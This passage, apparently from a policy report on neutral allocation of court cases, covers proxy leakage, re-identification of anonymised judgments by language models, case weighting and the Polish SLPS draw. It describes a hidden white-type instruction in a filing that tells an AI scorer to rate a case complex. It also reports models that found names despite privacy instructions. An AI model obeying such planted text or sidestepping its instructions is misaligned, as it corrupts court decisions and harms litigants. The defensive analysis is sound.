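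Imagine the eviction court runs the test on 1,000 recent claims, 300 of them from large landlords. Always guessing "not a large landlord" is right 70% of the time. A model that uses the law firm, the filing day, the exact sum and the page count is right 94% of the time. Without the law firm it still gets 88%, because batches of filings and 14-page templates also help identify large landlords. When the court then replaces the day with the month and the exact sum with one of three bands, accuracy falls to 76%. Dropping the page count as well lowers it to 71%. The standard error with 1,000 claims is about 1.4 points, so the last model has no clear advantage over the baseline. The court then repeats the test for other targets, including the result. It should keep one batch of filings untouched for a final check, because after many rounds on the same claims a model may fail by luck.

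Case data can make the outcomes of a few cases highly predictable even when a model's average accuracy is modest. The full model of Lera and colleagues was right about 61% of the time overall, but at least 95% of the time when it gave a plaintiff's win or loss a probability above 90%, which it did for about one document in twenty. Someone who wanted to steer cases could concentrate on those and leave the uncertain ones alone. So the court should check how often the model is right when it is most confident, as well as its average accuracy.

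Lera and colleagues found that always guessing settlement, the most common result, was right for 45% of documents. A model with only basic structured features reached 58%, and adding the full text, similar earlier cases and the records of the judges and law firms raised this by only three points. They suggest that the facts of a case may already reflect the influence of its judge and lawyers. If so, deleting the law firm's name removes less information than a court might expect. The 58% overstates how well a model could predict on the day of filing, because the basic features included later events such as rulings on motions to dismiss. A court would therefore need to run the test on the data its own system holds at the time of the draw.

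### What language models can recover

Free text is the hardest field to test, because nobody can list in advance which details could identify a case. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2024) concluded in *Anonymity at Risk?*, an early study of Swiss court decisions, that language models posed a minimal risk to anonymity in the vast majority of cases. Since then, models have become able to search the web and check their guesses.

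In 2026 an American appeals court and the judiciary's governing body published reports on a federal judge's misconduct that omitted the judge's name, sex and district. Above the Law's *Judiciary Tried To Hide 'Sex In Chambers' Judge's Name* (2026) recounts how two AI models with the reports and web access both identified the same judge in about ten minutes. Bloomberg Law later confirmed the name with a source. Two of the clues were details that the people drafting the reports probably did not think of as identifying. The judge hired clerks for staggered two-year terms, and the reports used the title "District Attorney", which ruled out every judge in Florida, where local prosecutors are called State Attorneys.

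Larger studies use texts whose subjects the researchers know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real profiles, removed the direct identifiers and had an AI agent try to identify the users. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their own profiles are easier to find than most.

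Re-identification succeeds much less often when the material offers fewer clues. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) examined 24 interviews with scientists, chosen because they mentioned particular research projects, and linked 6 to specific people. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews in *AgentDoxx* (2026), they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%).

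Because nobody knew the true identities in that collection, Wen and Li built one with known identities. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers and tested 15 set-ups of current models. The best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so an attacker would not need a provider's permission. Wen and Li also took a sample of the interviews that models had identified and masked all the named people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the sample.

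Unlike most tenants, the subjects in that study had answered questions in public and had their own web pages. In the German experiment, six people spent up to 35 minutes on each of ten district court judgments and did not correctly identify a single private person, though they made many false identifications. Evert also reports that a few attacks succeeded in a set of 17 more prominent judgments that the team had anonymised thoroughly, mostly because the press had covered the case. An AI agent with more time might do better than these volunteers.

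For case allocation, however, the main worry is the landlords, insurers, banks and government agencies that appear in court every week. They have the most to gain from steering, and they leave far more traces than private individuals do. The insurer was one of the two things Evert's volunteers identified. An allocator can also be biased without an exact name, since knowing that a party is "a large landlord" is enough.

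Automatic removal of identifiers has improved, but small error rates add up. Evert's team built a system that finds 98.9% of the directly identifying passages in German tenancy judgments. If each judgment contained 30 such passages and errors were independent, about 28% of judgments would keep at least one (1 − 0.989^30). Maier (2026), however, reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that his group ran up to 15 detectors together on German medical text, and that with enough of them the result has become very safe. A court could do the same, and could also use a language model to look for what a name detector would miss. New Law Journal quotes the Chancellor of the High Court, a senior English judge, as saying that some judges found an AI tool useful for spotting combinations of details that might identify someone.

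### What a passed test leaves open

A leak test only covers the data and the model that the tester had. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how much the data matters. They had a model fill in the gaps in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked everything identifying. For indirect identifiers, such as dates and places, the model restored the exact original wording 0.9% of the time with no background documents, 12% with summaries and reports from the same court, and 69% when the documents included the original judgment. A second model then ranked the 127 possible people. The right person was in the top ten for 28% of the masked judgments, and for 61% after the first model had filled in the gaps with access to the original. Random guessing would put the right person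 in the top ten 8% of the time.

Court staff can open the full case file, and in some countries the public can too. A realistic test should therefore include attempts to match the allocator's records to the public register and to predict facts from those records. The court can't test against newspaper articles or models that don't exist yet. Evert notes that nobody can quantify an attacker's background knowledge for free text, so there is no way to calculate how many people a text could still refer to. Repeating the test every year helps with future draws, but the court can't retract records it has already released.

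### Keeping conflict checks and weights out of the draw

If the court removes every revealing field, it loses information it needs. It can't tell whether a judge owns shares in Zenith without Zenith's name, and it can't balance workloads without some idea of how much work each case involves. But no single program needs all of this information, so the court can divide these tasks among several programs and limit what each one passes to the next.

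| Step | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict check | Names of parties and lawyers, judges' declared interests | The judges who may sit |
| Weighting | Category and a few coarse features | One of a few case weights |
| Draw | A random code for the case, the judges who may sit, their loads | One judge |
| Load update | The judge drawn and the case weight | The judge's new load |

The draw doesn't need the new case's weight, because the odds depend only on the loads the judges already carry. The exception is a rule that keeps heavy cases away from busy judges. The weight should then have only a few possible values, such as "light", "medium" and "heavy", because a score such as 3.47 could identify a case almost as well as its number.

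The conflict check should come before the draw. Otherwise the draw is repeatable, as in the eviction example, and a clerk can invent a conflict to get another judge. The order makes no mathematical difference. If m of n judges may sit, a uniform draw from the m gives each a chance of 1/m. Drawing from all n and starting again whenever a conflicted judge comes up gives each of the m a chance of (1/n) ÷ (m/n), which is also 1/m.

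Exclusions can become proxies too. If Adler's sister works for Zenith, Adler can't hear any of Zenith's claims, so when the draw program receives a pool without Adler, the claimant is probably Zenith. A uniform draw doesn't use that information. The program needs only the number of eligible judges, say three, and returns a number from one to three, which another program turns into a name. A draw weighted by workload also needs each judge's load, which could still reveal who is excluded.

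Without Adler in the pool, Zenith's claims also have different odds from everyone else's. Strictly, this breaks the definition of neutrality, unless the court groups cases by their lawful exclusions and publishes the groups. Grouping them this way is reasonable as long as the exclusions follow from conflict rules and nobody can create them at will.

Even if the court withholds the time stamp, the draw program can use a clock to time the requests, and eight in one minute would still point to Zenith. To prevent this, the court can collect the day's filings, shuffle them and send them to the draw together.

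Some allocation steps need the documents. Since 2020, France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, has used a tool that helps route appeal briefs to its civil chambers. Such a tool has to read the brief, but it only has to pass on a chamber, and a draw among that chamber's judges could run without the brief. If a court uses a language model for this sorting, telling it to ignore the parties' identities is poor protection. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, correct identifications fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches. It is safer to strip identifying details from the text first, cut off web access and accept only a chamber or category from a fixed list as output.

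### Does a random draw need any data?

A simpler proposal is to draw every judge uniformly at random and give the software no case data. The draw itself would then be very hard to bias through proxies. It would also be easy to inspect, because a program with one or two inputs leaves little room to hide a rule. A program that receives the law firm's name and ignores it is also neutral, but someone could later change the code to use the name.

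The cost is uneven work. Suppose 20 judges share 5,000 cases a year, of which 95% have a weight of 1 and 5% have a weight of 10. With n cases, a chance p of getting each one and a case weight w, the standard deviation of a judge's yearly load is

√(n × (p × E[w²] − p² × E[w]²)),

where E means the average over all cases. Here that is about 38 points on an average load of 363. Among 20 judges, the busiest would typically finish the year about 140 points ahead of the least busy, a gap of roughly 40% of an average load. Over a single month, the gap would usually be larger than the average monthly load. A large court with similar cases might accept this, but a small one with a few enormous trials probably could not.

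The proposal also covers only the last step, the draw. Before that, someone has to decide whether the case belongs to this court and division, whether it is related to a pending case, and which judges have a conflict. All of these decisions use case data, and they can affect which judge gets the case more than the draw does. If a clerk files Zenith's eviction claim under "commercial leases", and only Costa and Dunn hear those, a random draw will still produce a landlord-friendly judge.

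The court also has to keep the data, because an auditor checking whether Costa and Dunn received too many of Zenith's claims has to know which claims were Zenith's. The full record, including the pool and the odds for each draw, should therefore be in a separate store that auditors can read but the draw program cannot.

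## Weighting cases by complexity without encoding the outcome

When a case arrives, an allocator that balances workload has to estimate how long it will take. Courts base these estimates on how long earlier cases took, using either a fixed table of case weights or a complexity score that a rule or trained model calculates for each case. But the time an earlier case took depended partly on its judge, its lawyers and its result, so a complexity score can let all three influence how new cases are assigned.

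### How courts turn time into weights

CEPEJ counts only the time judges spend on a case, not the time they wait for parties, witnesses and experts. A case can therefore stay open for two years and still have a low weight.

The most precise way to collect the data is a time study, in which judges must carefully log every task for several weeks or months, but this is expensive. A Delphi panel is cheaper. Experienced judges estimate the times separately and anonymously, discuss the results, and repeat the process until they agree, though they may all share the same mistaken belief. Staff can also count the pages, hearings and decisions in a random sample of closed files. CEPEJ recommends combining methods, for example a time study for common types of case and a panel for types that are too rare to time.

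The method that CEPEJ adopted in December 2025 starts with the choice of one main purpose, such as hiring judges or assigning cases. A working group that includes judges then sorts cases into a manageable number of types, collects counts and times for each type, and adds them up. CEPEJ illustrates this with invented figures, in minutes:

| Work | Standard case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the first documents | 2 documents × 9 pages × 4 = 72 | 4 × 11 × 4 = 176 |
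| Reading later documents | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | 7 × 8 × 4 = 224 |
| Interim requests and similar events | 3 × 10 = 30 | 11 × 10 = 110 |
| Interim hearings | 2 × 11 = 22 | 5 × 11 = 55 |
| Final hearing | 30 | 38 |
| Writing the decision | 11 pages × 20 = 220 | 24 × 20 = 480 |
| Total | 406 | 1,083 |

If the standard case has a weight of 1, the complex one has a weight of 1,083/406, or about 2.7. Published coefficients can raise the weight further for features that add work. The working group tests the formula on a copy of the court software, then pilots it in courts of different sizes before every court adopts it.

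American federal trial courts have weighted cases since 1946. For the 2004 version, the courts' research agency replaced time logs with the records of about 300,000 closed cases and time estimates from more than 100 judges, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Announcement of New Weights to the Courts*. Apart from small adjustments, such as one for cases with many parties, the formula was

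weight = sum over all events of (events per case × minutes per event) / 441,

where 441 minutes is the total for the median type of case. The Federal Judicial Center's *Final Weights Material Presented to the Statistics Subcommittee* gives the figures for each type. An average patent suit had 0.025 jury trials of 2,826 minutes each, which contributes 71 minutes. Rulings on summary judgment, which can end a case without a trial, contributed 0.438 × 1,200 = 526 minutes, and rulings on other substantial motions 0.868 × 1,080 = 937. With the remaining events, the total was 2,080 minutes, for a weight of 4.72. A Social Security case took 277 minutes and had a weight of 0.63.

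A single estimate can account for most of a case's weight. In federal challenges to a death sentence, 93% of the 5,685 minutes behind the weight came from the estimate that one summary judgment ruling takes 110 hours. The resulting weight was 12.89, so one challenge counted as much as 129 suits over defaulted student loans, weighted at 0.10 each. According to U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Selected Terms*, the current weights, in use since 2016, are 3.7 for death sentence challenges and 0.16 for student loan suits, so one challenge now counts as much as 23 loan suits.

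The American weights are for estimating how many judges a court needs. CEPEJ warns that a system built for staffing would not suit assigning cases within one court. Errors in single cases largely cancel out over the thousands of filings behind a staffing decision, but in an allocator they change the chance that a particular judge gets a case. The counting rules can also be wrong for allocation. The American system gives no weight to a civil case that a higher court sends back, so an allocator using it would assign a judge such a case without adding to the judge's recorded load.

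### What handling time contains

To train a model that scores complexity, a court needs a label, the past value that the model learns to predict. Handling time is the obvious choice, but it depends on how the case ended. In CEPEJ's example, a standard case that settles before the final hearing saves the judge 250 of the 406 minutes, because the judge has no final hearing to hold and no decision to write. If insurers usually settle and public landlords don't, a model that uses the type of party as an input will score insurers' cases as simple, and its scores will partly reflect how cases are likely to end.

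*SMaRT* (2026), a proposal for assigning mediators to court cases, uses data on 30,633 mediations in Kenya from 2016 to 2025 and also finds that their length depended on the type of case and the outcome. Length here is calendar time, which is a poor measure of hours worked, but a court that has never run a time study may have no better training data.

Lera and colleagues go further and define a case's complexity as their model's uncertainty about the outcome, measured by the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the predicted chances of a plaintiff's win, a loss and a settlement. With logarithms to base 2, a case with chances of 90%, 5% and 5% scores 0.57, and one with three equal chances scores 1.58. The measure is useful for studying litigation, but using it as a case weight would build an outcome forecast into allocation. A track for "simple" cases would collect near-certain winners and losers, some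 of which might still take weeks to hear.

Lawyers also affect the complexity label. Rulings on summary judgment and other substantial motions made up 70% of the time in the patent calculation, so a firm that files many motions makes its own cases look complex. People without a lawyer could make their cases look more or less complex, since they file fewer motions but may need the judge to explain the procedure. If the score decides which group of judges hears a case, having no lawyer changes who decides it. The Federal Judicial Center also acknowledges that the weights reflect it when overloaded courts give cases less time than they deserve. A type of case that judges have neglected will therefore look easier than it is.

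Weighting cases by complexity threatens neutrality only if cases in the same published category have different weights, because the difference may come from a party, a law firm or a past judge.

### A slow judge and a law firm

Suppose a tribunal hears 1,000 appeals over disability benefits a year, all equally hard. Judge Ekman, who writes long decisions, takes 500 minutes over each appeal, and Judge Farrow takes 300. Each hears 500 appeals. A firm called Harbour Law files 200 of the 1,000. Under an old rule that gave Ekman one half of the city, 160 of Harbour's appeals went to Ekman and only 40 to Farrow. The average handling times are

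Harbour Law: (160 × 500 + 40 × 300) / 200 = 460 minutes

other firms: (340 × 500 + 460 × 300) / 800 = 385 minutes.

The tribunal now replaces the old rule with a model trained on these times. If the model receives the firm's name, or a proxy such as the client's postcode, it predicts 460 minutes for Harbour's appeals and 385 for the rest. The tribunal sends every appeal predicted to take more than 420 minutes to its senior judges. They grant 35% of appeals like these, while ordinary judges grant 50%. All 200 of Harbour's appeals go to the senior judges, so about 30 more of its clients lose each year. The tribunal never gave the model any outcomes, and nobody there meant to treat Harbour's clients differently.

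Retraining makes the mistake worse. If the senior judges take 600 minutes over an appeal, the new data will show that Harbour's appeals take 600 minutes, and the model will raise its prediction. Ordinary judges no longer hear Harbour's appeals, so no new case can show that the score is wrong.

Courts can't assume that they assigned past cases evenly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined the bail decisions of 21 judges and found some difference in the mix of cases they received. A judge who looks slow may therefore have had harder cases, which complicates correcting the label.

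### Routing and load

The threshold put Harbour's clients at a disadvantage. Appeals scored at 419 and 421 minutes are about equally hard but go to different groups of judges, so a small scoring error can change which group hears a case. A court can reduce this effect by drawing at random between the two groups when a score is close to the threshold. In the example, an even draw for every score from 380 to 460 minutes would have given Harbour's clients the same odds of getting a senior judge as everyone else. The drawback is that some long cases go to ordinary judges and some short ones take up senior judges' time.

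A case's weight also adds to the judge's load, which affects other people's cases. Suppose that in the eviction court, where Adler and Brandt are the judges more sympathetic to tenants, only Brandt hears the 12 fraud trials a year. The allocator shares out 400 eviction claims, each with a weight of 1, so that all four judges end the year with equal loads.

If a fraud trial has a weight of 5, the total load is 12 × 5 + 400 = 460, or 115 per judge. The fraud trials take up 60 of Brandt's 115 points and leave room for 55 evictions. Adler hears 115 evictions, so 170 of the 400 tenants (42.5%) get Adler or Brandt, who often side with tenants. If the weight is 10, the total is 520, or 130 per judge. Brandt then has room for 10 evictions and Adler hears 130, so the share falls to 140 of 400, or 35%.

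The allocation can still be neutral, but a change to the weight of fraud trials has lowered tenants' average chance of a sympathetic judge by 7.5 percentage points, so anyone who can edit that weight has some influence over evictions.

### Gaming the score

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies what happens when people know how a model scores them and can alter their data. The designer publishes a rule, and each person then changes their data if the gain exceeds the cost. With the formula for the value of a judge from the section on judge effects, a claimant will alter a filing when

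S × Δp > cost of the change,

where S is the sum in dispute and Δp is how much the altered filing raises the claimant's chance of winning by leading to different judges.

Suppose a court sends every claim of more than 500 pages to a senior panel, which grants such claims 12 percentage points more often than other panels would. On a €100,000 claim, being heard by that panel is worth an average of €12,000. If an extra page costs €2.50, a claimant with a 300-page file can reach the panel by adding about €500 worth of pages, and padding remains worthwhile for up to 4,800 extra pages. The court could raise the threshold to 5,300 pages, so that padding would not be worthwhile for anyone whose unpadded file is under 500 pages. But claimants with unpadded files of 2,000 pages would then have to pad as well, and those who didn't or couldn't afford to would lose the panel their cases need.

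Inputs that are hard to fake are therefore better. An unnecessary defendant is harder to add than an unnecessary page, because the defendant will respond and may recover legal costs. Some changes aren't gaming, such as dropping a weak claim to get onto a faster track, which reduces the work. Usually only the claimant can change the inputs, because the allocator scores a case when it arrives, before the defendant has filed anything.

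Ten tenants with the same complaint can sue together or separately. The 2004 American system gave each civil suit one weight, regardless of the number of parties, but weighted each criminal defendant separately. An allocator using the civil rule would count the tenants' joint suit as one case and their separate suits as ten. If the score also rises with the number of claimants, their lawyer can choose which side of the threshold a case falls on by choosing how to file.

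The choice of label matters just as much. A fraud claim against a business might be classed as "other fraud", which had a weight of 1.70 in 2004, or as a civil claim under the American racketeering law, which had a weight of 4.78. Nobody gained from the higher weight then, because the weights were used only for staffing figures. In an allocator with a threshold at 3, the label would determine which judges could be assigned the case.

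If a language model reads the filing, its wording can affect the complexity score. A lawyer with access to that model or a similar one can easily redraft a claim until the predicted score crosses the threshold. A filing could also include an instruction to rate the case as complex, in white type that no human reader would notice. Converting filings to plain visible text removes hidden instructions but does not stop lawyers from wording claims to change the score.

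Litigants do exploit openings of this kind. The Moscow plaintiffs reportedly filed duplicate suits even without a score to manipulate. Before adopting a score, a court can test how easily litigants could manipulate it. It can give lawyers a few hundred closed cases and a fixed budget, ask them to pad, relabel, split or redraft the filings without changing the facts, and count how many cases cross a threshold.

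### An urgency score from India

*A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes software to schedule India's roughly 52 million pending cases. The software scores each case on its age, its severity, the legal provisions involved and a priority level of urgent, medium or ordinary. Lawyers or court registrars enter these details. The software sets hearing dates and does not choose judges, but an allocation system could easily use a similar score. The weights for provisions of criminal law came from consultations with lawyers and judges, and a regression model then adjusts the weights using the outcomes of closed cases.

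Among five sample cases, a murder case marked urgent has a weight of 0.95 and a hearing on 15 July 2025, while a contract claim marked ordinary has a weight of 0.45 and a hearing on 30 August. Yet an assault case with a weight of 0.50 has to wait until 15 September, although a higher weight is supposed to mean an earlier date. The likely reason is that each day's list reserves 50 places for new cases and 50 for old ones, and the contract claim was new while the assault case had already had two hearings. Whoever sets that quota can therefore affect the order as much as whoever sets the weights.

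The priority level is the weakest input because the lawyer who would benefit from an early date may choose the level, and the proposal includes no specific check on that choice. Lawyers who mark every case urgent would get earlier dates, unless all lawyers do so, in which case the field is useless. It is also unclear which outcomes the model learns from and why the outcomes of old cases should affect how soon a new one is heard.

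In a test on 10,000 invented cases, the model had an F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, of 99.7%. This is weak evidence of how it would perform in real courts, because a model can do very well on invented cases by recovering the rule that generated them, and the invented cases don't include lawyers who exaggerate. The proposal's safeguards are expert review of the weights, regular audits and a pilot in a regional court.

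### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give every case in a published category the same weight. A trained score would even out workloads only slightly better. Suppose a judge hears 245 cases a year that take 400 minutes each on average, with a standard deviation of 400 minutes within each category. Even if all judges get the same number of cases in every category, a judge's yearly total would have a standard deviation of 400 × √245 ≈ 6,260 minutes, or about 13 working days. A model that explains 30% of the variation within categories would cut this to 13 × √0.7 ≈ 11 days at best, so the court would take on all the risks of a trained score to reduce the standard deviation by about two days.

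A small court with a few enormous trials can't rely on this averaging, but it can avoid scoring cases by complexity. It can publish a rule that takes judges out of the draw for a fixed period once one of their trials passes a set number of hearing days.

A court that wants a finer score can limit the inputs to facts known at filing. CEPEJ distinguishes these facts, such as the number of defendants and the declared value, from those that emerge later, such as the number of hearings and whether the case ended in a decision on the merits. *From Citations to Criticality* (2024) applies a similar limit to Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases. It uses only the facts of the case to score priority, and uses the court's legal reasoning in a separate task, choosing leading decisions afterwards. Limiting the inputs keeps later events out of the score, but it doesn't correct a biased label or exclude Harbour's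 postcode, which is also known at filing.

**Weights set after the draw.** If the allocator draws the judge first and then adds the case's weight to that judge's load, the weight can't affect who gets the case. Harbour's clients would have had the same chance of getting an ordinary judge as everyone else. The drawback is that an already overloaded judge can draw a heavy trial. Parties could also game the system in a new way if the weight depends on anything filed after the draw. A landlord who has drawn Brandt and expects to file more claims could pad the current file to raise Brandt's load and make Brandt less likely to get the next ones. The court should therefore freeze the data for the weight at the draw, before the landlord knows whose load the padding would raise.

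**Labels corrected for the judge.** A court can remove each judge's usual pace from the training data:

corrected time = actual time − the judge's average + the court's average.

Ekman's appeals become 500 − 500 + 400 = 400 minutes and Farrow's become 300 − 300 + 400 = 400, so the difference between Harbour and the other firms disappears. But the correction works here because all the appeals were equally hard. If Ekman had been as quick as Farrow but had received harder appeals, the same formula would have removed the extra time those appeals required from the label.

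To distinguish a judge's pace from the difficulty of the cases, the court needs cases that both kinds of judge could have received. It can choose a small share of all cases at random and allocate them by lot, without using the score. If the share is 5%, about 10 of Harbour's 200 appeals a year are allocated without the threshold. If handling times have a standard deviation of 200 minutes, the average of 10 appeals has a standard error of 63 minutes, about as large as the 60-minute error the court is looking for. Reducing the standard error to 30 minutes takes about 44 appeals, or more than four years. For a firm with 20 appeals a year, the check would take decades.

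Judges who can raise the weights of their own cases can receive fewer new cases, and a court president who can raise the weights of a particular judge's cases can push that judge out of the draw. CEPEJ recommends that a designated body oversee all changes, with a full review at least every ten years and smaller updates every year or two. The court should also publish each change before it takes effect and apply it only to cases filed later.

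Strict limits leave known errors in place for a while. In 2004 the American weight for espionage and terrorism cases was 1.08, about the same as the weight for selling drugs. It was based on only 12 closed cases, none of which had gone to trial. The judges' committee in charge kept this weight until it had more data and decided to consider the burden of such cases separately. Where the law changes quickly, a small update can work better. A later edition of U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Selected Terms* records interim weights, in force from October 2025, for motions to change a prison sentence.

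Weights also cause problems when nobody maintains them. According to the Tennessee Comptroller's *Weighted Caseload Studies*, the state stopped updating its study of trial judges' workload after fiscal 2019, partly because the weights were out of date, and didn't order new weights until 2024.

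## Choosing how the judge is drawn

Once cases have weights and judges have loads, a court still needs a rule for using them to choose a judge. Rules differ in how evenly they spread the work, how easily an outsider can guess the next judge, and how well they match judges to cases. To compare them, suppose ten full-time judges share 500 cases a year in one published category. Every case has a weight of 1, so each judge should get 50.

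In a uniform draw, every judge has a 10% chance at each case, and studying earlier assignments doesn't help anyone guess the next one. But by chance alone, the busiest judge will typically end the year with about 22 more cases than the least busy.

A shuffled deck removes nearly all of this unevenness. The court makes a deck with one card per judge, shuffles it, deals one card per case and reshuffles when the deck is empty, so the judges' totals never differ by more than one. But this makes assignments more predictable, because a judge whose card has been dealt can't come up again until the next shuffle. With ten judges, anyone who has followed the first nine assignments from a deck knows who will get the tenth case. Averaged over the whole deck, they can name the next judge 29% of the time.

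The table compares these two rules with a load-balanced draw, which favours judges with light loads, and with learned matching, where a trained model picks the judge.

| Rule | Gap between busiest and least busy judge | Best informed guess at the next judge | Fit between judge and case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | about 22 cases | right 10% of the time | none beyond the category |
| Shuffled deck | at most 1 | right 29% of the time, and always on the last card | none beyond the category |
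| Load-balanced draw among the four lightest loads | usually 1 or 2 | right 25% of the time | none beyond the category |
| Learned matching | depends on the caps the court sets | nearly always right, with a copy of the model and its data | best, by the measure the court chose |

Some courts assign cases in a fixed order rather than at random. In December 2026 the judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal voted to assign its pending cases to judges alphabetically, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026). A fixed order is easy to predict, but the parties had filed these cases before the vote, so they could not time their filings to get a particular judge. Anyone who controls the order in which the cases come up could still steer them to chosen judges.

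### The Polish draw, step by step

Poland's SLPS is a load-balanced draw with published rules. The justice ministry describes version 1.18, in use since June 2025, in gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025). The system works as follows:

1. At a scheduled time, it lists the waiting cases in each division and category of case, and takes them one at a time in random order.
2. For each case, it lists the judges who can take it. It leaves out judges with an exclusion from that case, judges whose intake the court has suspended and, normally, judges who are away for more than three working days in a row.
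3. It sorts the remaining judges by their load in that category, lightest first.
4. It forms the draw pool from the top half of the list, rounded up, but normally with no more than four judges.
5. It takes a number from a hardware random number generator, a device that gets its randomness from a physical process, and uses it to pick one judge from the pool, all with equal odds.
6. It adds the cost of the case to that judge's load.

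The cost is

case weight × 252 / (252 − days absent) × 1 / allocation share.

Here 252 is the number of working days the ministry assumes in a year. Days absent are counted over the past year, or since the judge began taking cases in the category if that is more recent. The absence factor stays at 4 for absences of 189 days or more. The allocation share is the fraction of a full caseload that the judge should receive, so it is 1 for a full-time judge and 0.5 for a half-time one.

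The formula gives judges cases in proportion to their availability. A judge who was away for 63 days, a quarter of the year, has an absence factor of 252/189, or 1.33. Each case adds a third more to this judge's load, so the judge reaches the same load as colleagues after three quarters as many cases. If the judge also works half-time, the load added by each case doubles. A case with a weight of 3 then adds 3 × 1.33 × 2 = 7.98, or about 8.

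Several features of this design help keep it neutral. The system's record for each draw contains the case's identifier, its weight and the number of judges needed, but not the parties or law firms. The weight counts only after the draw. The system also keeps a separate load for each category, so fraud trials could not push a judge out of the draw for evictions, as they did to Brandt in the eviction court. But a judge overwhelmed in one category still draws cases in the others at the normal rate unless the court lowers the judge's allocation share.

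Weights may play little part in practice. In 2018, the year Poland reported that SLPS had begun, it told CEPEJ that it had no case-weighting system, as Gajda-Roszczynialska notes in *System ważenia spraw*. The ministry's guide to SLPS reports, *Wyjaśnienie treści pełnego raportu z przydziału sprawy przez System Losowego Przydziału Spraw* (gov.pl), gives the cost formula without a weight, which amounts to a weight of 1 for every case.

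Staff still enter the allocation shares and exclusions, and Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that full automation is impossible. If the court relieves a judge of a case, the system can draw a new judge. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepted this practice in October 2026.

The system draws only one judge, even when three will decide the case. In version 1.18, the drawn judge, who prepares the case and writes the reasons, already belongs to one or more standing groups of three. The system picks whichever of these groups has the fewest cases, so the draw usually determines the whole panel.

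In October 2025, the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, announced that SLPS would choose only the first judge on a three-judge panel (300polityka, 2025). The other two would be assigned under rules that the court's president sets after consulting a board of the court. Żurek said that the old method had put the same judge on several panels at once and slowed cases down. But the other two judges form a majority, so if the president's rules leave any room for choice, the president may influence the result more than the draw does.

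### What the loads give away

With ten judges available, the four with the lightest loads each have a 25% chance of getting the next case, and the other six have no chance. The pool grows beyond four only when more than four judges seconded under one special rule are taking part. In an ordinary division with 40 judges, the draw is therefore still among four judges with a 25% chance each, whereas a uniform draw would give every judge a 2.5% chance.

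Anyone who knows the loads can therefore rule out most of the judges. The full report on a draw lists every participating judge's load before the draw, the judge drawn, and how much the case counts toward a judge's load. A reader can use it to calculate the loads after the draw, and from those the pool for the next case in that category.

The system makes this harder by taking the cases in each session in random order and updating the judges' loads after every draw. If 20 cases are waiting, a litigant doesn't know when theirs will come up, and small differences between the judges' loads can change several times before it does. If only one case is waiting, the litigant knows the exact pool.

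A single heavy case can create a large difference in load that outlasts a session. Suppose all ten loads are at zero when the half-time judge from the example above, here called Nowak, draws the case with a cost of 7.98. The other nine judges work full-time, and their cases cost 1 each. Nowak can't return to the pool until six colleagues have loads of at least 8. The other three can have loads of at most 7 by then, so this takes up to 6 × 8 + 3 × 7 = 69 cases. At 500 cases a year, Nowak is out of the draw for more than a month, and anyone with the reports can see this.

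The effect doesn't depend on case weights. An ordinary case with a weight of 1 counts as 2.66 against Nowak, which keeps Nowak out of the pool for up to 24 cases.

A return from leave has the opposite effect. A full-time judge who is away for 25 working days misses about 50 cases, and the nine colleagues each gain between five and six points of load. The returning judge has by far the lightest load and stays in the pool until that load catches up, which takes about 29 cases, or roughly three weeks. During that time, the judge's chance of being drawn for a new case is 25% instead of 10%. A litigant who knows when the leave ends can file in those weeks to improve the odds of getting this judge.

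If five of the ten judges are sympathetic to landlords, and their sympathies are unrelated to who is in the pool of four, the pool will contain at least three landlord-friendly judges about 26% of the time. A landlord who sees the loads and files only at those moments gets a friendly judge at least 75% of the time instead of 50%. If friendly judges grant claims 20 percentage points more often than the others, the landlord's chance of winning rises by at least 5 points, which is worth at least €5,000 on a €100,000 claim. The draw is still random, but the allocation is no longer neutral, because the choice of judge depends partly on who was watching the loads.

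### Special rules for small courts and new judges

With only two judges available, half the list is one judge, so the ordinary rule would always pick the judge with the lighter load. SLPS therefore adds the judge with the heavier load to the pool and enters the other twice, so the judge with the lighter load has a two-thirds chance of being drawn. If both work full-time and all cases have the same weight, their totals differ by 1.5 cases on average. An observer who always guesses the judge with the lighter load is right two times out of three.

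If the judge with the lighter load has more than twice the other's allocation share, the system enters that judge in the draw as many times as the ratio of the two shares, rounded up, to a maximum of eight. For example, a full-time judge with a lighter load than a quarter-time colleague gets four entries to the colleague's one, and so an 80% chance of being drawn.

A court can also mark a judge as building up a caseload, for example after an appointment. If this judge is first or second on the list, the system gives them three of the four places in the pool, which is a 75% chance of getting the case. A judge who is third gets two places, or 50%, and one who is fourth gets the usual 25%. A judge who starts 40 points behind nine colleagues would keep the 75% chance for about 55 cases. During that time, anyone who knows about the new judge can guess who will get a case and be right three times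 out of four.

After every assignment, the system also adjusts all the loads so that they don't grow without limit. It subtracts the smallest non-negative load among the judges taking part from everyone's load. For example, loads of 12, 13 and 15 become 0, 1 and 3. Subtracting the same number from every load leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect the odds.

The exception is a judge whose intake the court has suspended, because the system doesn't adjust that judge's load. A judge on leave falls behind colleagues and has to catch up afterwards, while a suspended judge comes back roughly where they left off. Whether a court records a break as leave or as a suspension therefore affects how many cases the judge gets in the weeks after returning.

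### Random and learned assignment in China

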